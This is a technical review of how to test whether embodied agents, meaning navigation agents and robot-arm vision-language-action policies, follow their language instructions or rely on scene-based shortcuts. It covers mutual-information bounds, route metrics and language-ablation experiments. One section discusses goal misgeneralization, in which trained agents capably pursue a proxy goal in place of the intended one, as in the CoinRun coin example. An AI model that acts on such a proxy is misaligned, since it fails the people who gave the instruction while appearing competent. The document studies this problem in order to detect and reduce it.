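# Verifying that embodied agents follow instructions rather than proxies

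## How following a proxy can look like following an instruction

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot arm or a program that steers a camera through a scanned building. Many now take instructions in ordinary language. An agent's policy is the function that turns its observations and the instruction into actions. Engineers usually obtain a policy by training on recordings of tasks done properly, each paired with a sentence naming the task.

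Training an agent to follow instructions can go well by every visible measure and still produce a policy that relies on something other than the instruction. If a certain kitchen always appeared with the same chore in the training recordings, the policy can pick the chore from the look of the kitchen alone. A proxy is a cue or goal that coincided with the instruction in training and that the policy uses in its place. In familiar settings, a policy that uses the proxy behaves the same way as one that uses the instruction, so the two are hard to tell apart.

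### Routes through buildings and tasks on tables

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent follows written directions using camera images. Much of the research builds on Room-to-Room (R2R), a dataset that *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced, made from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. One of its instructions begins "Head upstairs and walk past the piano through an archway directly in front," then has the agent turn right at the end of the hallway and wait by some moose antlers. The agent has never seen the building, and it succeeds if it stops close to the goal. The dataset has 7,189 sampled routes, each the shortest path between its endpoints, and crowd workers wrote three sets of directions for each.

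In the original R2R, the agent jumps between fixed camera positions, and a route takes four to six jumps. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the routes into continuous 3D reconstructions of the same buildings. The agent can now go forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or stop, and an average route takes about 56 of these actions. Later work calls this version R2R-CE. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one episode.

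Robot arms increasingly run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), and some navigation agents are VLAs too. A VLA is a model pretrained on images and text from the web, then fine-tuned to output robot actions (Kadam and Parsa, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). Instructions for arms tend to be short, such as "put the spoon on the towel". In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave that instruction in simulation to three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. All three consistently reached for a can of Coke instead. The spoon and Coke tasks were both in the training pool, but in different parts of it.

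### Following as a dependence

Following an instruction means acting in a way that depends on its words. If the scene and history stay fixed and the instruction is swapped for another that the agent could also carry out there, a policy that follows instructions will change its actions to match. *NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) calls this property instruction-action binding and tests for it at forks in a route, for instance where the agent could either turn left or carry on up the stairs.

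The new instruction has to be feasible, because an order to turn left into a wall has no correct response to look for. The tester also needs to know which actions the new instruction calls for and check that the policy's actions change to match, since an unfamiliar sentence may change its behaviour just by disrupting it. Rewording the instruction for the same route is a different test. A faithful policy should behave as before, but so will a policy that ignores the words.

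This definition concerns behaviour and leaves open whether the policy understands "stairs" in any richer sense. It also allows for degrees, so a policy may depend on the instruction at one fork and hardly at all at the next.

The desired policy is p(a | v, ℓ), a distribution over actions *a* given both what the agent has seen, *v*, and the instruction, *ℓ*. By contrast, a policy that uses only the scene is p(a | v).

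### Why training data may not separate the two

A scene usually permits many tasks, but people record demonstrations of only a few of them. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cabinet, which in robot datasets almost always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet". *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a navigation robot might be told to go to a door only when a door is in view.

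Bayes' rule gives the relation between the two policies:

p(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The scene gives a prior over actions, and the fraction corrects that prior for the instruction. If the scene already determines the instruction, the numerator and denominator both equal one for the instructions and actions that occur in the data, so the correction disappears and leaves the scene-only policy.

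The average size of the correction is the conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v). This is the drop in uncertainty about the action when someone who already knows the scene also learns the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The quantity has a direct meaning for training. If a policy learns by predicting the demonstrator's actions, and its loss is the negative log-probability of those actions, then I(a; ℓ | v) is exactly how much lower the best achievable loss is with the instruction than without it. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the drop in uncertainty about the *instruction* on learning the action. Entropy over a set of possible instructions cannot be negative, and therefore:

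I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

When the scene nearly determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, and the instruction can add almost nothing to the prediction of actions.

In a kitchen with a bowl, a stove and a drawer, two tasks are possible, "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl in the drawer". If the action is a single choice between the two destinations and the demonstrator always obeys, the action reveals the instruction completely. H(ℓ | a, v) is then zero, so the information that language adds equals H(ℓ | v).

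| Stove / drawer demonstrations, out of 100 | Information from the instruction (bits) | Demonstrations matched by always choosing the stove |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 | 90% |
| 99 / 1 | 0.08 | 99% |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the bottom row, a policy that follows instructions and a policy that always goes to the stove have the same training error, and they behave differently only when someone asks for the drawer.

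In real episodes, the instruction matters less than the table suggests. Both tasks start with picking up the bowl, and the right movement for that part is the same under either instruction. Once the arm is halfway to the drawer, the camera image is enough to identify the task. The instruction matters most around the point where the arm turns one way or the other, which may be only a few steps in a long recording.

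Lian and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that, once this information vanishes, a model cannot in theory learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the scene already captures. If every kitchen comes with its own chore, the instruction predicts the chore as well as the kitchen does, so a policy that took the task from the instruction would also fit the data perfectly. The bound shows that training gives no reason to prefer that policy. Whether the model learns to rely on the instruction or the kitchen depends on which is easier to learn under the training procedure and on what the pretrained model already had.

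Xing and colleagues hypothesize that VLAs tend to rely on vision over language because neural networks tend to learn simple, high-variance features first, and the parts of Open X-Embodiment look very different from one another but have similarly worded instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues report in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) that VLAs keep much of their success on familiar tasks when testers delete the instruction, which fits this hypothesis.

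Xing and colleagues also deliberately produced the problem on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a widely used VLA, on two batches of demonstrations, one pairing camera position A with instruction C and the other position B with instruction D. Given instruction D from position A, the arm did C. Its success rate on swapped pairings was 0.2, and human raters put its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. The shortcut score fell to 0 and success rose to 0.75, although none of the new demonstrations showed D from position A. It was enough that the policy could no longer infer the instruction from camera position. The experiment covered only one arm and one policy, but the result is what one would expect from the bound.

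In the paper's simplest case, two batches have nothing in common, and the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies of tasks and viewpoints inside the batches. If each batch has only one task and one viewpoint, C is zero and the correlation is perfect.

Glossop and colleagues give a lower bound on the same quantity. Let *c* be a simple command, such as "turn left", that one can compute from the actions. Then I(a; ℓ | v) is at least H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v). This bound is large when many different commands occur for the same observation and the full instruction determines which one applies. They therefore attach several instructions, each with its own actions, to one observation. They acknowledge assuming, rather than proving, that more of this information makes a policy follow language better.

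### Capable behaviour toward the wrong goal

AI alignment researchers call what the stove policy does goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reward to train agents in CoinRun, a platform game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles to reach the end, and generally ignored the coin. They define goal misgeneralization as earning low reward in a changed environment because the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. If the agent instead dies or gets stuck, that is a capability failure.

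They name two necessary conditions: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but stop correlating with it later. A robot dataset with one chore per kitchen meets the second condition by construction.

The phrase "appears to optimise" is hedged because it is easier to show that a policy uses some proxy than to show which one. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right, though further experiments favoured "move right".

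The CoinRun definition assumes learning from reward, whereas most VLAs learn by imitation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that covers any kind of learning and adds a requirement that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. The paper provisionally counts a model as capable if a little tuning would enable it to do the task. In the kitchen example, if the arm has never learned to open drawers, then putting the bowl on the stove when told to use the drawer is a capability failure. A fair test needs alternative instructions that the arm has the skill to carry out.

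One of their examples resembles the case where an agent doesn't use its instruction. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following, even though it could observe its mounting negative reward, which showed that the order was wrong.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which situations can expose a proxy. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. Asking for the stove in the stove kitchen is non-distinguishing, so running a thousand more such episodes would not improve a test. Asking for the drawer is distinguishing. Even then, a proxy policy can achieve the true goal by chance, as when the coin happens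 to lie on the way to the end of the level. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see.

The problem is worse when situations that distinguish the instruction from the proxy are rare in training. Suppose training accepts any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing situations make up no more than a share ε of training, then some acceptable policy pursues the proxy throughout and fails once such situations become common. In the 99-to-1 kitchen, always choosing the stove lowers the average return by 0.01, so training with a tolerance of 0.01 would accept that policy.

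The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, not that training will find it, and the experiments show no fixed threshold. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game where the reward began in a fixed corner, the agent kept using location until the reward could appear anywhere in quite a large region. As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the situations where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible performance. This requires trainers to be able to create those situations and reward behavior in them correctly.

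### Where a discriminative check can sit

A discriminative check tests whether an instruction and a trajectory match. It can be separate from the agent, built on the agent's own encoder, or computed from the probabilities the agent uses to pick its actions.

A separate model can judge whether a trajectory matches an instruction. Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, describe VLN-BERT, which scores how compatible a path is with an instruction, so the agent can navigate by selecting a path. Krantz and colleagues mention "speaker" models, which generate instructions from paths and can rerank candidate trajectories. A good judge would reject a trajectory that puts the bowl on the stove when the instruction specified the drawer. When the instruction specifies the stove, it would correctly accept both the faithful policy and the scene-only policy, because both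 trajectories match the instruction. A judge trained on the same lopsided data may also have learned the same proxy.

Designers can add an extra output to the agent's encoder, the part of the network that turns images and words into internal features. They can train this output to judge whether an instruction matches a path, while also training the agent to choose actions. If the output does well, the features contain the information needed to compare the two, but the part of the network that chooses actions may still not use that information.

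LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, shows where the gap lies. It trains the policy's own backbone so that the instruction is easier to predict from action-related features plus the scene than from the scene alone. The justification is Bayes' rule again, in logarithms:

log p(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The two sides are equal if the probabilities are exact. But a trained network produces words from one output and actions from another, and these outputs aren't guaranteed to agree.

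Sun and colleagues score one fixed sequence of actions under two instructions and check whether it becomes more probable under the instruction that calls for it. Of these checks, this is the closest to the definition of following, and it can detect a preference too weak to change the chosen action. For the same reason, a positive score may reflect a shift that never alters a movement. The check also requires access to the policy's action probabilities. Navigation agents in R2R-CE choose among four actions, so the calculation is exact for models that expose these probabilities. Many robot-arm policies generate continuous movements by flow matching, the current default in frontier systems according to Kadam and Parsa, and provide no short list of probabilities to compare. For arms, Fang and colleagues check which object the gripper touches.

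## What success rates and route scores leave undecided

Most papers on embodied agents report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task. In R2R, the agent succeeds if it stops within three metres of the goal, so an agent that found the goal some other way gets the same credit as one that followed the directions. Navigation researchers partly addressed this by scoring the route as well as the destination.

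### Scoring the route

In the formulas below, R is the described route and Q is the agent's path, both written as lists of positions. L is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and D is the three-metre threshold. S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Success weighted by path length (SPL) penalises wandering:

SPL = S × L / max(length of Q, L)

An agent gets full marks for taking the shortest path, whatever route the instruction described. In R2R every described route is a shortest path, so the score rarely shows whether an agent followed the description or just took the shortest path. To separate the two, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) built Room-for-Room (R4R) in *Stay on the Path*. They joined pairs of R2R routes, and their instructions, wherever one route ended close to the start of the other. In the R4R validation set for unfamiliar buildings, the described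 routes average 20.2 metres, while the shortest paths to the goal average 10.1 metres.

They also proposed a score called coverage weighted by length score (CLS). It starts from coverage, C, which is high when the agent passes close to every point on the described route:

C = average over the points r in R of exp(−distance from r to Q / D)

An agent that covers a fraction C of the route should walk about that fraction of its length, so the expected length is E = C × length of R. Walking more or less than E lowers the score:

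CLS = C × E / (E + |E − length of Q|)

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, introduced an alternative, nDTW. Dynamic time warping pairs up the points of two paths in order, never going backwards, so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. The score is then:

nDTW = exp(−total distance / (number of points in R × D))

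A variant called SDTW equals nDTW when the agent succeeds and zero when it fails.

Suppose a kitchen, hall, library and dining room sit at the corners of a square, with six metres between neighbours, and a door joins the kitchen directly to the dining room. The instruction is to leave the kitchen, go through the hall and the library, and stop in the dining room. One agent follows this route and walks 18 metres, while another takes the door from the kitchen to the dining room and walks six.

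The short-cut agent visits two of the four points on the route and comes no closer than six metres to the other two. Its coverage is (1 + e⁻² + e⁻² + 1) / 4 = 0.57, which gives an expected length of 10.2 metres and a CLS of 0.40. For nDTW, the best pairing matches the hall with the kitchen and the library with the dining room. The total distance is 12 metres, so the score is e⁻¹, or 0.37.

| Score | Described route | Short cut |
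|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 1 |
| SPL | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| CLS | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| nDTW | 1.00 | 0.37 |

SPL actually prefers the agent that skipped most of the instruction.

Ilharco and colleagues point out that CLS ignores order. If an agent were told to walk a lap of the four rooms starting with the hall, but walked it in the opposite direction, its CLS would still be 1.00, while its nDTW would be 0.20. They also had nine people rank simulated paths by how acceptable each would be from a robot told to take a given reference path. nDTW agreed with the rankings better than CLS in 162 cases and worse in 46. The raters saw drawings of paths but no directions in words, so the study supports nDTW only as a measure of similarity between paths.

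Both kinds of score remain in use. *Following Route Instructions using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports SPL and CLS on R2R, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) lists nDTW and SDTW among its metrics.

### Why a perfect route is not enough

These formulas all compare one path with another, and none includes the instruction. The agent that walked through the hall and library would therefore score 1.00 even if it had ignored the directions and gone that way because someone had shut the connecting door. Showing that the instruction caused the route requires a second run with a different instruction, as at NavBind's forks.

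A tester can learn more from an average over many episodes than from a single perfect score. If the instructions describe several routes from the same spot and nothing in the images favours one of them, an agent that ignores the instructions cannot do well on all of them. A high average is therefore stronger evidence of instruction following when an agent without the instructions would do poorly on the same routes.

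Jain and colleagues measured this for two agents. They rewarded one for getting closer to the goal and the other for reaching the goal with a high CLS. Then they tested both in unfamiliar buildings with the full instruction, with only its last five tokens (roughly, words), and with none. These are the CLS results on R4R, as percentages:

| Agent | Full instruction | Last five tokens | No instruction |
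|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for reaching the goal | 20.4 | 20.4 | 17.4 |
| Rewarded for the goal and CLS | 34.6 | 25.3 | 23.0 |

A random walk scored 22.3, so the goal-rewarded agent followed the described routes no better than chance, although it reached the goal about twice as often (28.6% against 13.8%). The CLS-rewarded agent scored 34.6 and did use the instruction, but an agent that ignored the instruction could get most of that score.

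On R2R, the goal-rewarded agent's success rate was 41.1% with full instructions, 22.2% with only their last five tokens, and 13.0% with no instructions. The end of an R2R instruction usually names the stopping place, so this agent got a good part of the instructions' benefit from knowing where to stop.

### Training without language

Researchers can measure how well the scene alone predicts the task by training a policy without language. To learn how much a policy trained with instructions depends on them, they can delete the instructions after training.

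Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained early R2R agents with the instruction replaced by zeros. When training showed the agents only correct routes, the agent without language succeeded in 16.6% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings and the full agent in 19.6%. When the agents instead acted on their own predictions during training and learned from corrections, the figures were 13.3% and 21.8%. The apparent value of the instructions therefore depended on the training method as well as the dataset. Thomason and colleagues recommended testing every new system once with language removed and once with vision removed, and reporting both results.

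*Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) removed vision from two of the best R2R agents of the time. One, Speaker-Follower, did better in unfamiliar buildings without images, succeeding in 35.2% of episodes instead of 29.0%. The other's success rate barely changed (39.7% against 40.5%). Images did help in the training buildings, which suggests the agents had learned what particular staircases and sofas looked like and could not recognise new ones.

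The R2R simulator helps an agent that cannot see, because it offers only the moves that are possible from each position. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch and there is only one left turn, the agent can follow it without finding the couch. These agents depended on the instruction, so they would have passed a test that only checked whether performance dropped without it, but they often did not use the landmarks it named. They were small recurrent networks and their scores are out of date, but a modern agent could fail in the same way.

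For robot arms, Lian and colleagues ran three pilot experiments before building LangForce. Each compared a VLA trained on images alone with the same design trained on images and instructions.

The first used 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark. The policy trained without language succeeded in 44.6% of episodes, against 47.8% for the policy trained with it. With 50 trials per task for each policy, this 3.2-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The gap varied widely between tasks, though. The policy trained without language did worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%) but better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%). A benchmark's average success rate can therefore change little when language is removed from training, even if some of its tasks need language.

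The second experiment used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated arm tasks in four suites. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene is paired with one task. Without language, the policy succeeded in 90.2% of episodes on Spatial (compared with 97.8% for the standard policy), 99.6% on Object (98.8%) and 86.0% on Long (92.0%). LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks in one scene, and success there fell from 97.4% to 9.8% without language.

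That 9.8% is what one would expect from an arm that can do all ten tasks but has no information about which one was requested, since whichever it does will be the right one a tenth of the time. Unlike the 98.8% on LIBERO-Object, the standard policy's 97.4% is therefore good evidence that the instruction determines which task it does in this scene. It is weaker evidence that the policy understands the instruction, since each sentence might only trigger a memorised movement, a possibility that *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) investigates.

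In the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different. The policy without language reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 with language. They call these losses "comparable", though the first is more than 50% higher. In the simulator, the policy without language almost never succeeded, and they call this result the key evidence for a shortcut based on vision. It shows that any scene cues this policy had picked up were useless in new surroundings. But the standard policy, trained on the same data, succeeded in 55.2% of SimplerEnv episodes. If it had been relying on the same cues, it should have failed too.

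All three experiments test a policy that never received instructions. They show which benchmarks a policy could pass without using instructions, but not whether the standard policy uses the ones it is given.

The same uncertainty applies to improvements in success rate. LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, and Lian and colleagues conclude that the policy has learned a true causal dependence on language, but better grasping would also raise success.

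LangForce predicts the instruction from action-related features, which come from 64 learned tokens placed before the instruction. These features therefore depend only on the images, and they give an ideal predictor no information about the instruction that the images lack. The method's Bayesian derivation requires features of the action actually taken, so it does not fully explain why the method works.

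### Deleting the instruction from a trained policy

Fang and colleagues tested three VLAs without instructions, although all three had trained on LIBERO with them. OpenVLA-OFT has seven billion parameters, and π0.5 is the successor to π0. The table gives success rates in per cent, first with the instruction and then without it.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
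| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.1 → 69.1 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 96.9 → 51.7 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 94.2 → 18.5 |

The three averages are within three points of each other with instructions but range from 18.5% to 69.1% without instructions. Policies with nearly the same benchmark score can therefore perform very differently when the instructions are removed.

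π0's performance drops the most when the instruction is empty, but this doesn't establish that π0 follows instructions best. Every training example included a sentence, so an empty instruction is itself unfamiliar input. A policy may fail because it needed the information in the words or because the unfamiliar input disrupted it.

π0's results suggest that the blank did some of the damage. The scenes in the other three suites contain enough information to identify the task, since the policy that Lian and colleagues trained without language did well on them. On LIBERO-Goal, losing the instruction should leave a skilled policy at about 10%, where the other two policies ended up. π0 got 3.4%, which implies that it completed any of the ten tasks in only about a third of episodes. It may have frozen, or started one task and drifted toward another.

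A small drop is easier to interpret. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT lost 0.2 points, so the blank instruction hardly disturbed it, and it did the right task without being told which one. Its 98.4% success with instructions is therefore no evidence that it follows them. The result also does not prove that the policy ignores instructions when it has them. It may do the usual task when given no instruction and still do a different one if asked. Deleting the words cannot distinguish such a policy from one that always ignores them, because the words and the scene never conflict. Fang and colleagues then created such conflicts in LIBERO-CF, which pairs familiar scenes with instructions for different tasks.

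It helps to record what the arm does as well as whether it succeeds. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials with no instruction. The grasps centred mainly on the object from the training task, which looks like habit rather than confusion.

Because a blank instruction is an unusual input, Jain and colleagues also tested their navigation agents with arbitrary instructions written for other routes, which were ordinary text of typical length. The results were similar to those with no instruction, which suggests that the blank input had no special effect. However, an agent that faithfully follows the wrong directions will also leave the reference route, so a low score on this test does not rule out perfect obedience.

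Another option is to leave out the instruction at random during training, so that the policy gets used to blank instructions. Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5 and then gave it new instructions in familiar scenes from one LIBERO-CF suite. The gripper touched the named object in 9.5% of episodes, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary π0.5. Training with some instructions missing had apparently made the policy rely even more on the scene, so a tester who uses this method studies a different policy from the one in question.

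### Understanding the task and being able to do it

Success rates mix in a further ingredient, physical skill. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, divide a VLA's work into semantic mapping, which turns images and instructions into a representation of the task, and physical action decision, which picks movements suited to things like weight, friction and the shape of the contact. They write the policy as π(a | z_sem, z_phys), where z_sem is the semantic representation and z_phys the physical context. In their view, the field has been assuming without a test that z_sem is enough:

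π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

A success rate does not settle three questions. The first is whether a success came from understanding the task, from robust physical skill, or from test episodes that resemble training. Even if a tester could tell these apart, the second question is whether the ability came from web pretraining or from robot data, since an object that is new to the robot data may be common on the web. The third is whether the robot can still recognise an impossible or unsafe request. Benchmarks give only instructions that the robot can carry out, so they would not reveal whether fine-tuning had destroyed the pretrained model's ability to do this.

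They go too far in claiming that a model pretrained on images and text cannot in principle encode physical properties such as mass and friction, however large it is. People write a great deal about which things are heavy or slippery, and a model can learn those associations. VLAs also train on robot recordings, which contain the consequences of actions. The case against success rates doesn't depend on their claim about pretraining.

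They propose varying one factor while holding the other fixed. A tester can change the instruction in an unchanged scene to measure semantic ability, or keep the instruction and change the object's pose, surface or dynamics to measure physical skill. They also suggest using instructions that mention properties a camera cannot see, such as "the heavier cup", and scoring the choice of cup separately from the lift. If the two cups look alike, the robot would have to handle both before choosing, so this test needs a policy that can explore.

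Some evaluations score choosing the right action separately from carrying it out. *From Intention to Execution* presents 50 simulated tasks on which VLAs tend to attempt the right action but have trouble executing it precisely in unfamiliar situations. Fang and colleagues also count which object the gripper touches, so a model gets credit for a correct choice even when the grasp fails.

Separating intention from skill does not show where the intention came from. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the semantic representation comes from both the image and the instruction, so a policy that guesses the task from the scene could still get a perfect intention score on familiar requests.

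## Training agents to match instructions with paths

If success rates cannot show whether an agent used its instruction, researchers can train the agent to compare instructions with paths. In *Transferable Representation Learning in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave a model an R2R instruction and a path and trained it to judge whether the two belong together, a matching task they call cross-modal alignment. They then copied the model's encoders into a navigation agent and trained the agent in the usual way. Matching was an auxiliary task, an extra training objective that is separate from choosing actions and is meant to improve the agent's representations.

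Even after an agent learns to match instructions with paths, the part that chooses its actions may not use what the agent learned. The matching model also turned out to rely on a proxy.

### Making pairs that do not match

R2R contains only correct pairs, so the model also needs negative pairs, in which an instruction comes with a path it does not describe. Huang and colleagues kept the human-written instruction and changed the path in one of three ways:

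- **Path substitution** uses another R2R path from the same building.
- **A random walk** has the same length as the real path and shares its start or its end, but the other end is more than five metres off.
- **Partial reordering** keeps the first and last positions and shuffles those in between.

Each correct pair of instruction and path got ten negatives: four path substitutions, three random walks and three reorderings. Nobody had to label them, because a detailed instruction is very unlikely to fit an altered path.

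The three kinds differ in difficulty. If the instruction begins "Exit the bedroom" and the substituted path starts in a bathroom, the mismatch is visible in the first image. A reordered path is harder to detect because it starts and ends in the right places and passes every landmark, but in the wrong order.

### From a matrix to a score

One encoder turns each word of the instruction into a vector (a list of numbers) that also reflects the neighbouring words. Another turns each position on the path into a vector that also reflects the positions before it. The alignment matrix, A, has a row for each word and a column for each position. Each entry is the dot product of the word's vector and the position's vector, which is large when the two are similar.

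The model reduces this matrix to one number in two steps. For each word *l*, it takes a weighted average of the row, with softmax weights that favour large entries:

c(l) = sum over positions j of A(l, j) × exp(A(l, j)) / [sum over positions k of exp(A(l, k))]

The result is close to the largest entry in the row, so it measures how well the word fits its best position. The model then averages over words with softmin weights, which favour small values:

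score = sum over words l of c(l) × exp(−c(l)) / [sum over words k of exp(−c(k))]

This is close to the smallest c, so the word that fits worst largely determines the score.

Suppose the instruction consists of "door" and "bed", and the path goes from a doorway to a bedroom:

| | Doorway | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| "door" | 4 | 0 |
| "bed" | 0 | 4 |

In the row for "door", the softmax weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so c is 3.93. The row for "bed" gives the same value, so the score is also 3.93. If the path instead ends in a bathroom, where nothing resembles a bed, the row for "bed" becomes 0 and 0, and its c is 0. The softmin puts 98% of the weight on that word, and the score drops to 0.08. A plain average of the two c values would have been 1.96.

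If the path instead visits the bedroom first and the doorway second, the columns swap and the score is still 3.93, because the formula, like CLS, ignores order. The model can detect a reordered path only because the encoder makes the vector for each position depend on what came before it. Adding a detour to a third position that fits neither word lowers the score only to 3.86, because the formula matches every word to positions but doesn't require every position to match a word.

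### Predicting the next scene

Huang and colleagues added a companion task called next visual scene. From a summary of the path so far, *h*, the model has to pick out the features of the view one or two steps ahead, *v*, from a set that also contains views from negative paths. It rates each candidate by f(v) = exp(vᵀWh), where W is a learned matrix, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the true view's share of the total:

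loss = −log[ f(true view) / sum of f over all candidates ]

According to the abstract, this prediction is conditioned on the instruction. But the formula contains only visual features, and according to the paper's own discussion of results, the task does not train the language encoder.

The measure of matching was AUC, the chance that the model scores a random correct instruction-path pair above a random incorrect one. As a percentage, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The incorrect pairs in the test used only random walks and reordered paths, because substitutions were too easy.

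| Training | Familiar buildings | Unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 82.6 | 72.0 |
| Next scene | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| Both | 84.0 | 79.2 |

The middle row is odd because next-scene training never uses the instruction, yet the resulting model scores above chance on a task that is supposed to require it. This is likely because some negative paths look wrong by themselves. A reordered path jumps between places that are not adjacent, and a random walk can double back, which the shortest paths in R2R never do. Every correct pair contains an untouched R2R path, so a model can partly distinguish correct pairs from incorrect ones by judging whether the path is sensible.

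That would also explain some of the rise from 72.0 to 79.2, since next-scene training teaches the model which view should follow which. The natural control is to score the same pairs with the instruction hidden, much as Thomason and colleagues trained navigation agents without language. The test left out substituted paths, which are genuine R2R paths and so are hard to reject from the order of views alone.

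### The matcher's own proxy

The same team had earlier found a matcher taking a different shortcut. In *Multi-modal Discriminative Model for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained a matcher with substituted paths as its only negative examples. It reached an AUC of 83 on new pairs of that kind but only 64.5 on random walks and reordered paths. Their explanation is that the matcher could do well by looking only at the first or last position.

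The scores are consistent with the matcher looking only at the ends of paths. A matcher that did so would score 50 on reordered paths, which keep both ends. If the test had equal numbers of reordered paths and random walks, the overall score of 64.5 would then require 79 on random walks, close to the 83 the matcher got on substitutions.

They also plotted the alignment matrix for an instruction that begins "Turn right and exit the door" and ends in a bedroom. For a matcher trained on all three kinds of negatives, the high values ran roughly along the diagonal, with "exit the door" matched to the image of the door. The matcher trained on substitutions showed no clear pattern, except perhaps near the end. The plot illustrates the explanation, but a single instruction is only a weak test of it.

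This has the same structure as the stove kitchen example. In training, paths whose ends matched the instruction also matched it in the middle, and the loss did not reward checking the middle.

Matchers trained on just one of the two harder kinds of negatives scored 60.5 and 63.1, below the one trained on easy negatives (substitutions). Training on all three kinds together gave 72.0, and starting with substitutions before moving to the harder kinds gave 76.2. The easy negatives apparently helped the model start learning.

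The scores also depended on how familiar the building was. The best matcher gave human-written instructions a mean score of 0.679 in familiar buildings and 0.382 in unfamiliar ones. Machine-written instructions for the training buildings averaged 0.501, although many had garbled middle sections. A fixed threshold for "matches" would therefore tend to reject good instructions in unfamiliar buildings and accept bad ones in familiar buildings. This problem does not show up in an AUC computed within one set of buildings.

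### Harder negatives

A matcher trained only on altered paths learns to detect bad paths but may still miss bad instructions. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, therefore altered the instructions as well. They swapped directions ("left" for "right"), swapped objects and rooms, or removed, repeated or reordered phrases. They also added a path alteration that replaces a single position with a nearby one. Their matcher compresses the instruction into one vector and the path into another, then compares them.

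They then trained it on one kind of alteration at a time. The table gives AUC for some of these runs. The last column uses real instructions. R2R's own instructions counted as good, and machine-written ones counted as good if at least two of three people following them reached the goal.

| Altered pairs in training | Direction swaps | Object swaps | Phrase changes | Replaced position | Real instructions |
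|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Direction swaps | 89.0 | 72.0 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 68.9 |
| Object swaps | 70.3 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| Phrase changes | 70.1 | 72.5 | 85.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Replaced position | 70.7 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 94.6 | 72.1 |
| All six kinds | 84.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 73.7 |

In these columns, training on each kind of negative taught the matcher to detect that kind and almost nothing else. The matcher would produce the row for object swaps whether it had learned to check nouns against images or to detect the odd wording that swaps leave behind.

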